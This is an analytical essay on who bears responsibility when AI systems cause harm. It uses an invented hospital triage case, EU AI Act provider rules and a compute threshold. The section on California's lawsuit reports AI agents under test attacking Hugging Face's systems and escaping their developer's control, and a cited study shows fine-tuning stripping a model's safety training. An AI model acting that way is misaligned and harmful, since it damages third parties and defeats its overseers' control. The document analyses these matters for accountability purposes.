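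The example closest to the chest pain case is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, meant for rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss as few cancers as possible, which means more false alarms. Matthias thinks we can't justly hold the programmer responsible when a healthy patient gets a frightening diagnosis, because the programmer had already made the system favor the less harmful kind of error. Requiring an expert to check each result wouldn't help either, because the system exists for places that have no expert, and Hospital D could make a similar argument about its nights.

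But people controlled a good deal in this example. They chose which way the system would err, and somebody chose to use it without an expert. C made a similar choice if it told its assistant to discourage unnecessary emergency visits. That policy would have made wrong answers like the one this patient received more likely, even though nobody at C chose that answer.

Matthias considers a manufacturer that can say 97% of its lifts perform within 1% of the optimum. He doesn't think a statistic like this can settle who is responsible for a particular failure. Much of the later debate is about whether he is right.

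The point about learning in use also applies less well to the invented case. The assistant does not learn from patients, and its weights stay as B published them, so C and D can test the same model that patients will use. They still can't read what it has learned or try every sentence a patient might type.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that this gap existed in large organisations before learning machines, because of the problem of many hands. AI adds new cases and makes them harder to understand.

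| Gap | What is missing | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | All four organisations took care |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain what happened and why | D's doctors can't tell the patient why the assistant advised waiting |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to a forum | D is a public hospital, but C, a private company, made the choices that D must explain |
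| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | C's managers think only about shorter queues |

Each gap has its own causes. Doctors may be unable to explain the assistant's advice because neural networks are opaque or because information about the system is kept secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that technology firms withhold engineering details to deter industrial espionage and keep their customers. Public accountability suffers when software shifts discretion from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for outside contractors.

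Active responsibility can fail when a manager believes that limiting harm is somebody else's job. It can also fail when people know their duty but lack the training to carry it out or the ability to resist pressure from above.

So even if a rule made C pay the patient, the patient might never learn why the assistant gave that advice, and C's managers might treat the payments as a running cost. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "legal solutionism" to expect new liability rules to fix everything, and they also criticise expecting this of technical fixes such as explainable AI. They favour designing the whole system of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and capacities. For D, this might mean a night nurse with the time to read conversations about chest pain and the authority to overrule the assistant.

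### Can careful people leave a gap?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes between sceptics, who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, people who accept the gaps without much concern, and people who are concerned about them.

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) describes moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new technologies. This challenges Matthias's assumption that responsibility lapses whenever people lack enough control. People do get angry with machines, and the anger may be useful if it leads somebody to correct them. But the assistant can't compensate the patient or give a reliable account of its reasons, so a practice that held only the machine responsible would leave the patient with very little.

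Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks for a clearer account of when these gaps occur. On Königs's definition, a responsibility gap exists only when a system's autonomy means that nobody can justly be blamed for what it did. Königs imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks. She can't control or predict what it does, and it injures bystanders. Hardly anyone would excuse her, because she should have done more to foresee and limit the harm.

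The conclusion therefore does not follow from Matthias's second step. The engineer had no control over the vehicle's particular mistake, but she controlled whether to test the vehicle and whether to send it out. The same is true of C if it released its assistant without testing it on chest pain. Anyone who still believes in responsibility gaps must either excuse careless people, which is implausible, or show how a system's autonomy excuses careful people who would otherwise be to blame. Königs thinks nobody has properly described cases of the second kind, but doesn't rule them out.

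Some philosophers would deny that harm which follows careful conduct leaves a responsibility gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that harms caused by autonomous machines are either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others like them. On their view, what matters is whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable. Simpson and Müller made a similar argument in 2016, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions, and we accept that nobody is to blame.

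Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable, but they think the comparison with bridges comes close to begging the question. Engineers have long-established standards for bridges, while people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI. This seems to be the strongest surviving part of Matthias's argument. C tried hundreds of descriptions of chest pain, but there is no agreed standard for whether it should have tried thousands, or included patients who write in a second language. Until somebody sets one, C can call almost any amount of testing reasonable, and the patient will find it hard to prove otherwise.

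*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) challenges Matthias's claim about foresight in the case of AI agents, which are systems that choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. It argues that in negligence law, people need to foresee the kind of harm but not exactly how it happens. Deployed agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so an organisation that deploys one ought to know that this could happen again. The agent's unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse the organisation for ignoring it.

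The argument works well for the assistant. C could not have foreseen one patient's odd phrase, but it could foresee that the assistant would sometimes underrate chest pain. Matthias was probably wrong to set statistics aside so quickly, because a known error rate is a good reason to take precautions. C is still not necessarily to blame for every error that remains, since foreseeing the risk would not make it careless if it had done everything it reasonably could about it.

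Blycha and colleagues also describe a practical problem they call the legal attribution gap. Somebody may well be responsible for an agent's action, but existing legal processes are too slow to trace the evidence to that person. Blycha and colleagues propose registering agents and tying each one to an identified legal person, so they have some interest in emphasising how bad the tracing problem is. Still, this problem differs from Matthias's, and better records would help with it. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also proposes separate concepts, splitting responsibility gaps into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

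### Does a gap matter?

Königs argues that we needn't worry much about responsibility gaps even if they exist. One common fear is that they encourage harmful behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can legitimately avoid blame will have less incentive to improve safety. This concern is much weaker if, as Königs insists, careless people can still be blamed, because then only careful people escape blame. But a company that has just met the standard of care has no further blame to avoid by doing better. It may still do better if it has to pay for the harm anyway. Königs, too, separates a moral duty to pay for damage from deserving blame.

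Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) that a gap which bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity which bothers nobody. This looks largely like a dispute about what "gap" means. Königs had already considered defining gaps as bad, and said that no gaps exist under that definition. Under either definition, the patient has a damaged heart and would like somebody to explain how it happened.

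### Responsibility without fault

Other philosophers accept that there may be nobody to blame and look for another way to make somebody answerable. Kiener (2022) asks whether people could close such a gap at will by taking responsibility, much as they give consent or make a promise. Kiener rejects an earlier proposal that military commanders accept liability in advance for autonomous weapons, and suggests instead that people could make themselves morally answerable, even after the harm has happened. C's chief executive could tell the patient, "I will answer for this," and would then owe the patient an explanation that nobody owed before.

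Kiener's proposal keeps the link between control and blame but does not require prior control for answerability. It would help the patient with the second gap in the table. But C's chief executive may prefer to say nothing, and the statement would have little effect unless somebody could enforce it.

In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals are obliged to take responsibility for the systems they create because they are morally entangled with those systems, somewhat as parents are with what their children do. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window should apologise and see to the repair, even if the parent supervised the child perfectly well. Similarly, the people who built the assistant should respond to the patient even if they did nothing wrong.

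Goetze's idea of entanglement captures something the sceptics miss, which is that we would think badly of engineers at C who heard about the injury and felt it had nothing to do with them. It is less clear how far entanglement reaches. Lab A's engineers also helped to create the assistant, but so, more distantly, did the people who wrote the software that A used for training. Parents, by contrast, are few and easy to identify, and they usually have years of influence over the child. Using Goetze's idea to assign duties would require a rule for where entanglement ends, and accepted roles might supply one.

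In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher goes further and welcomes some of the gaps. People sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs or fails somebody, and making such a choice can weigh heavily on them. They may pretend that the choice wasn't tragic, make it and live with the consequences, or hand it to somebody else, who then carries the burden. Danaher argues that handing it to a machine could spare everyone that burden, provided that we accept the resulting responsibility gap. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, notes that Danaher focuses more on moral responsibility than on legal liability. A tragic choice by a machine could therefore still lead to compensation.

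Danaher's argument might apply to a system that decides which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. It doesn't apply to the chest-pain case, where there was a right answer and nobody would have lost much if the assistant had given it. Even in the intensive-care case, somebody has to decide which patients the system will favour, so people still make part of the tragic choice, though the machine may make that part harder to see.

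### When the nearest person takes the blame

People still blame somebody when nobody deserves the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, though that person barely controlled the system. She calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

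One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused more on these than on how automation had left the crew unprepared.

The person in the crumple zone may be partly at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

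Hospital D could easily create a crumple zone by accident if it hired one night nurse to watch fifty conversations at once. If the nurse missed the message about chest pain, D could say that a qualified person was in charge. The human oversight that BSA wants deployers to arrange can be a safeguard, but a nurse who lacks the time, information or authority to step in mainly gives the hospital somebody to blame.

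Experiments on how people divide blame give some support to Elish's worry. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed whichever had made it more, human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. This result is worrying for the night nurse, because the nurse and the assistant would both have made mistakes.

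People do sometimes blame AI systems, though. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments with 200 participants each, using short descriptions of bail decisions that involved either a human or an AI system. Participants blamed humans and AI systems to a similar degree and expected both to justify their decisions. But they assigned humans more of the forward-looking kinds of responsibility. They seem to have separated blame from responsibility for making things go well, much as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend.

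Blaming an AI system can also reduce the blame people assign to its makers. In three studies published in 2024, Joo found that participants blamed an AI system more when they saw it as having a humanlike mind. In that case they also blamed the company involved less if they had to divide blame between the parties, but not if they rated each party separately. A court that asks jurors to split fault into percentages is therefore using the form of question that favours the company.

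None of these experiments involved a chain as long as the one from A to D, and participants' reactions to a short story can't establish who deserves blame. The reactions do suggest that the public's initial judgment will depend on who was nearby and how human the machine seems.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. On 16 November the state of California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The models were experimental, so there was no integrator, deployer or customer. OpenAI had made the agents, was running them and was supposed to be supervising them.

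This case is a cleaner test of Matthias's argument than the chest-pain case because OpenAI can't point to another firm in a supply chain or to anyone in the night nurse's position. Any responsibility gap must come from the agents' unpredictability or from the number of people involved inside OpenAI.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI was well aware that its models do not behave predictably. Matthias treats unpredictability as a reason to excuse the maker, whereas California treats the maker's knowledge of it as a reason for more care, as do Blycha and colleagues, who cite the lawsuit.

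The state also claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. An incident would be strong evidence of what OpenAI could foresee in July only if OpenAI already knew about it by then.

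OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously, has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the hack, and will keep working with the Attorney General's office.

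This reply doesn't address foreseeability directly, and it may even help the state. If every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it, although the labs may have learned a good deal from the July attack itself. The comparison helps OpenAI more on reasonable care, where it could argue that it did what its competitors do. But an entire industry can be careless. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress, from groups including the testing nonprofit METR, that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain those models through written instructions.

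The state still has to prove its allegations. If it does, OpenAI will closely resemble Königs's negligent engineer, and there will be no gap in culpability, at least for the organisation. If OpenAI shows that it took all the care that was reasonable in July 2026, the attack will be one of the best real examples of the harm Matthias had in mind. Even then, OpenAI would have chosen to run the tests, and Goetze would say it had to answer for the results.

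The parties also disagree about whether OpenAI has answered for them. Publishing reports and sharing information is close to the answerability Kiener describes. But the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, OpenAI created an accountability gap by withholding information, and the gap is unrelated to how neural networks learn.

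The state also objects to what it calls "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. Joo's results suggest that a plaintiff has reason to worry about these, since people who picture the agents as having minds of their own may blame OpenAI less.

California argues that people who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law, along with restitution and any profits from the violations, Xinhua reports. Its claims rest on that law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. The court could therefore order OpenAI to change how it tests its models without deciding whether any particular person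 at the company deserves blame.

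## Identifying each party's role, and when modifying a model changes it

Criteria such as control and knowledge can be applied only once someone has found out who did what. A hospital that wants to know who is responsible for its AI assistant may start with only a contract and the name of one company. It has to trace the other parties involved from there, and should do so before anyone is hurt, while its suppliers still have little reason to be guarded.

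### Drawing the map

It is best to list the components before identifying the organisations, because one organisation can have several roles and a component may come from someone the hospital has never heard of. In the invented case, D's list starts with C's assistant. C can add the assistant's instructions, any output filters, and the model, which it got from B. B's download page lists A's model as the starting point. D should also include parts that aren't software, such as the web page where patients find the assistant and the arrangement for reading conversations at night.

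For each component, D then asks who supplied it, who changed it, whose name is on it, who sold it or gave it away, and who operates it.

| Component | Supplied by | Changed by | Name on it | Sold or given away by | Operated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B | A | A, free | Nobody in this chain |
| Medical version | B | Nobody since | B | B, free | C |
| Assistant | C | Nobody since | C | C, for a fee | C runs it for D |
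| Night-time service | D | Nobody since | D | D, free to patients | D |

A real map would probably also include a cloud company that owns the servers on which C runs the model. If D's website presents the assistant under the hospital's own name, the entry in the table's fourth column changes, which can have legal consequences.

D also needs to know what each party could observe and change. D could read the conversations but could do little more than switch the assistant off. C could rewrite the instructions, but it could see the conversations only if its contract with D allowed it. A and B could publish better weights, but B would learn of a fault only if somebody reported it, and A would probably never hear of it.

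The party most likely to see the chest-pain error could not correct it, and the parties that could were unlikely to see it. This doesn't settle who is to blame, but it means that D needs a way to send worrying conversations to C, and C needs a way to report faults to B. Both are easy to set up in advance.

Each entry should have a date and a version number. If C later replaces B's model without telling anyone, D's map will be wrong, and D may not find out until the error causes a problem.

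### Naming the roles

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, so the next step is to match each party to the Act's definitions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the definition of a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A clearly meets this definition. The website where A uploads its weights is not the provider, even though people download the model from there.

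C is the provider of the assistant, and D is its deployer. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* also reproduces definitions of two other roles, importer and distributor. An importer is based in the EU and brings in a system that carries the name of someone outside the EU. A distributor makes a system available in the EU without being its provider or importer. If C were a Canadian company selling through a French reseller, the map would need a row for the reseller.

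B's role is harder to determine. Giving its model away does not exempt it, but the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and a volunteer project may not be engaged in any. When several people develop a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but sometimes the group itself. These questions matter only if B has changed A's model enough to count as the provider of a new one.

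The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, uses different labels in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), approved in May. The framework divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It describes eight kinds of actor who work in them. Its definition of a model provider includes anyone who significantly modifies an existing model for distribution, but it gives no figure for how much change is significant.

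| Party | Role under the AI Act | Role in CoSAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| A | Provider of a general-purpose model | Model provider |
| B | Provider only if it changed the model enough, and its activity is commercial | Model provider |
| C | Provider of the assistant | Application developer |
| D | Deployer | User of the system, and the body that governs its use |

CoSAI's main rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. The "accountable" party must answer for the component, while a "responsible" party does the work. In one of its examples, an attacker tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such tricks and for documenting it, and the cloud company is accountable for keeping its customers' systems separate. The application developer should have checked the input and limited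 the chatbot's access to data. The organisation using the chatbot should have decided which data the chatbot could reach and prepared for an incident. Each party therefore has something to repair and can begin before anyone settles who was at fault.

In the chest-pain case, this scheme works fairly well for C and D. C is accountable for the missing check on chest pain, and D for having nobody on duty at night. But CoSAI's tables have a single column for the model provider, and this chain has two providers, A and B. Splitting the component into A's original weights and B's fine-tuning works for paperwork but not for behaviour, which, on Wang and colleagues' account, nobody can cleanly divide. A better way to keep the rule would be to make B accountable for the whole medical version, since that is what B published and C used, and A accountable for the accuracy of its own documentation. B's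 share is a big job for volunteers, and C may have to take it over if it wants to keep using the model.

CoSAI departs from its own rule when an AI agent works with little or no human supervision, because its framework makes the agent's platform and the application developer share accountability for the agent's behaviour. The framework also leaves consequences, liability and remedies to laws and contracts, so by Bovens's definition a CoSAI map identifies the actors but no forum they must answer to.

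### Where maps go wrong

D can't fill in the table by itself. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe an "accountability horizon", beyond which an organisation can't see who else is in its supply chain. D knows C, and C knows B, but D and A may never have heard of each other. They also stress that an outcome can depend on many organisations working together, often across borders, so an investigator who looks at one organisation at a time may miss how the outcome came about.

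The Act's fixed roles add to the difficulty. According to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than those roles suggest. Two careful people could map the same chain and disagree about who is a provider and who is a deployer.

The people who build the components may not think the harm has anything to do with them. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*. Many did not think the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were theirs to answer, or that they had the power or skill to address them. They often assumed this was a job for the next or previous person in the chain. Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of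 building software from separate parts that people can use without knowing how the other parts work.

Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common the attitude is, but it is easy to imagine in the invented case. B's volunteers could say that they didn't build the product, which safety depends on, and C's engineers could reply that the medical knowledge is in a model they didn't train. Both statements are partly true, and if D only asked each party what it was responsible for, none of them would mention chest pain.

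A list of components can encourage this, because it gives everyone their own part to look after. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion paper from CERRE, gives a hospital example of a problem that can arise between components. One AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. Another uses the score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the scoring system then releases a routine update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now means something slightly different, so the ward alarm may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Under the Act's definitions, perhaps nobody has substantially modified any of the three systems.

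The map should therefore have a row for each connection, with an owner. In the invented case, B's choice of medical text and C's instruction to discourage unnecessary visits may have done harm only in combination. C combined the two, so C is the obvious owner of the connection and should test how they interact. In Schnurr's hospital case, the obvious owner is the hospital, because it linked the systems. Schnurr, however, leaves the allocation open and asks the EU's AI Office for guidance on it.

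### When somebody else becomes the provider

A party's role can change without anyone intending it. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
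- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

C's assistant is very probably high-risk. Medical devices that need an outside body's approval fall into that class, and the Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients. C could try to avoid both categories by calling the assistant a source of information in its terms, but that may not work. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a system's purpose depends on everything the provider writes about it, including instructions and sales material. If C promised in a brochure that the assistant would tell patients how urgently they need care, that would count against C.

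If D renamed the assistant "Hospital D Symptom Guide", D would become its provider, although C and D could agree in their contract that C keeps the duties. None of the three situations applies to B, because they all concern systems and B published a model. C was already the assistant's provider because it built it. The situations would matter to C if A had sold a finished chatbot and C had adapted it for patients. Schnurr describes a company that adapts a general chat system for recruitment by sending it job applications with suitable instructions. The company becomes a provider even though it hasn't technically changed the system.

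Suppose hospital D buys a general assistant to help staff write letters, and busy nurses begin pasting in patients' messages and asking which are urgent. At some point the hospital may have become the provider of a triage system without any manager knowing. Schnurr discusses a similar gradual change in a personnel department and finds the law unclear. A low threshold for becoming a provider would include a great many ordinary users, while a high one would miss uses that matter. Schnurr thinks AI agents make this even harder, because an agent can start doing high-risk work while pursuing a broader task. D can reduce the uncertainty by either forbidding the use and checking that the ban works, or adopting it openly and taking on a provider's duties.

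It is also hard to say when a modification is substantial. Under the Act, a change is substantial if it was not covered in the initial conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose assessed. Adding video analysis to a system that ranks job applicants would very likely qualify. Schnurr is less sure about retraining the system on newer data of the same kind, adjusting its scoring through settings the seller provides, or replacing the underlying model. A provider that describes future changes broadly in its first assessment can make more of them later without a new assessment, so C has some influence over when D's adjustments would count as substantial.

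Schnurr wants the AI Office to publish criteria and worked examples, and to leave routine updates alone. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among the CERRE members that supported or advised the series, would presumably welcome this. But Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. This seems well worth doing for a medical assistant, because ten small changes to the wording of C's instructions could make it much less likely to advise anyone to go to hospital.

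When the provider changes, the original one stops being the provider of that system but must still help its successor. The amended article lists some of this help: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Schnurr had asked for a similar list before the amended text was available. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A company can reasonably refuse to support a use it has forbidden, but a hospital that ignores the warning is the kind of user that most needs to hear about known failures, and its patients never agreed to the terms.

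The original provider may not know that it has a successor because, according to Schnurr, the Act doesn't appear to require whoever modifies a system to tell its maker. C will still need a written agreement with its model's supplier, setting out the information and help C will receive. Article 25 exempts many free and open-source components from this requirement, but not general-purpose models, so C may need a signed agreement even if a group of volunteers supplies its model. Schnurr adds that a supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses might still owe help under this part of the article, because the exemption for such suppliers appears only in the other part.

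### When the rules apply

Most of this is not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has applied since 27 July 2026 and postpones the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. C's deadline could therefore differ by eight months depending on how the authorities classify its assistant.

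The delay occurred partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Mayer Brown notes that systems already in use before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though the position of public authorities is unclear. This gives C a reason to launch early and then change the product as little as possible. That incentive is unfortunate because a medical product should be improved whenever someone finds a fault.

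The Commission must also publish guidelines on Article 25. Schnurr described them as forthcoming in June 2026. Mayer Brown's survey of new guidance at the end of July covers high-risk classification, general-purpose models and transparency, but not responsibilities along the value chain. Until the guidelines appear, C and D would be wise to agree in their contract who will act as provider after each kind of change they expect.

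Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The one-third test

Those rules need their own test for when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act does not specify how much change that takes. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission considers that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models.

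The Commission's indicative criterion is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under this criterion, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose that A trained its model with 6×10²⁴ operations and B fine-tuned it with 5×10²². These figures, like the rest of the case, are invented. The limit is a third of A's total, or 2×10²⁴. B used about 0.8% of A's total and would need forty times as many operations to reach the limit, so A remains the only provider of a general-purpose model in the chain.

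Now suppose A never published its figure. If B can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces it with a fixed number. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that number is 10²³, the level above which the Commission usually treats a model that generates language as general-purpose. The limit is then a third of that, about 3.3×10²², and B is over it. For a model with systemic risk, the fixed number is 10²⁵.

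| What B knows about A's model | Limit | B, at 5×10²² |
|---|---|---|
| It took 6×10²⁴ operations | 2×10²⁴ | Well below |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3×10²² | Above |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3×10²⁴ | Well below |

The results are odd. If A doesn't publish the figure, B's limit is sixty times lower, so B could acquire legal duties because of A's omission. B can also then do a hundred times more training on a model with systemic risk than on an ordinary one before it becomes a provider. The Commission's explanation for relative limits accounts for part of this difference, since the same change takes more compute on a bigger model, but the result is still strange for a law meant to be stricter where the risk is greater.

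In practice, the fixed numbers may seldom matter for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, and a common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). If A trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, the total is about 6×10²⁴ operations. Even if B knew only that A must have used at least one trillion tokens, B could calculate a minimum of 6×10²³. A third of that is 2×10²³, four times what B used.

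Such a rough calculation may not count as an estimate, because the Commission expects providers' own estimates to be accurate to within 30%. But it would be unreasonable to ignore the calculation when it settles the question. A could make it unnecessary by publishing one number.

On the same assumptions, B's 5×10²² operations would mean training on about 83 billion tokens, a large amount of medical text for a volunteer project. A run on 100 million tokens would take only 6×10¹⁹ operations, far below the lowest limit in the table. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications may reach the one-third mark. Its guidelines allow the approach to change as the technology and market develop, but its *General FAQ* gives the same one-third figure and describes cases where modifiers become providers as exceptional.

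The FAQ also presents the test as firmer than it is. Under the guidelines, one third is an indicative criterion, each case needs its own assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A modifier far below one third could in theory still be a provider if it changed the model enough.

C could also become a model provider without training anything. If A first supplied its model outside the EU and clearly ruled out its use in the EU, but C built it into an assistant for European patients, the Commission would treat C as the model's provider. C would then have to document a training process it had no part in.

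### Does compute measure the right thing?

The Commission uses compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily, often before training begins. A change that uses a third of the original compute has probably involved a great deal of new data, so a new copyright policy and training data summary make sense. It may also alter a dangerous model in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. Because the limit is relative to the original compute, the same test applies to modifications of small and large models.

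The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It is an even worse guide to behaviour. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, broke down the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. A modifier could do that with far less than one third of the model's original compute. Teaching a model Finnish, on the other hand, could use an enormous amount of compute without affecting the heart advice it gives English-speaking patients.

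Some of the most important changes involve no training. C's instruction to discourage unnecessary visits used no training compute, but it may have done more harm than anything B did. Article 25 can cover such changes when someone makes them to a finished high-risk system. Schnurr lists new instructions, added tools, altered filters and weaker human oversight among the changes that could matter there. Schnurr proposes asking whether a modified system has new functions that create risk, or performs differently on its task or on qualities such as bias and robustness. Numerical thresholds could supplement these questions where practical, though Schnurr doesn't assess the one-third test.

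By that approach, B would look much more important, because its 0.8% turned a model that nobody had tested for medicine into one that C was willing to use with patients.

To judge whether the model's behaviour had changed, B would need to test it before and after fine-tuning, and the answer would depend on which tests B chose. B could not know its legal position until the work was finished. A small project can check a compute figure in an afternoon, however, and the Commission wanted a condition that the many people who modify models could apply easily. The Commission has left open the possibility of using benchmarks later, at least for deciding which models are general-purpose.

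How much the weakness matters depends on what the test is used to decide. If B did become a provider, it would have to document its modification, have a copyright policy and summarise the data it added, but its duties would cover only that modification, and open-source models are exempt from some of them. B would not have to find out whether its model recognises a heart attack. (A modifier that became the provider of a model with systemic risk would have heavier duties, including assessing and reducing that risk.) Compute is a tolerable way to decide who must write a data summary, but a poor way to decide who should look after a medical model. D should not conclude that B changed nothing important just because B is below the limit.

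A duty based on a model's purpose would fill much of the gap without adding much burden. Anyone who publishes a modified model for medical use could be required to test it on common emergencies and publish the results, however little compute the modification took. B already knows that its model is for medicine, because B chose the training text.

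## Dividing responsibility for one harm among several parties

When a hospital knows which parties contributed to an injury, someone may still have to decide how much responsibility each one bears. Courts usually assign percentages, because they have a single sum of money to divide. Asking who caused the injury seldom produces those percentages.

### Why causation rarely gives shares

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which a party's fault is a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened but for that fault. The test gives only a yes or no answer for each party. If three parties all meet it, the harm would not have happened without all three faults, and the test gives a court no way to divide the damages among them.

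Under the but-for test, sometimes nobody's fault counts as a cause of the harm. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss the standard example of two people who carelessly light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. The house would still have burned if only one of the fires had been lit, so neither person's fault counts as a cause. Insurance Times reported that the UK Supreme Court called the test "sometimes inadequate" in a 2021 dispute over insurance for businesses that had closed in the pandemic.

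The invented case has a similar problem if we add some details. C's filter is supposed to send anyone who mentions chest pain to the emergency number. As a backup, B's model should mark the conversation as urgent, and a nurse at D should read the marked conversations. The patient comes to harm only if the filter and at least one of the two backup steps fail. On the night of the injury, all three fail.

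C's fault passes the but-for test, since a working filter would have saved the patient. B's fault fails it, because nobody would have read the conversation even if the model had marked it. D's fault also fails it, because even if the nurse had looked, nothing would have been marked. B and D can therefore each cite the other's fault to deny that their own caused the harm.

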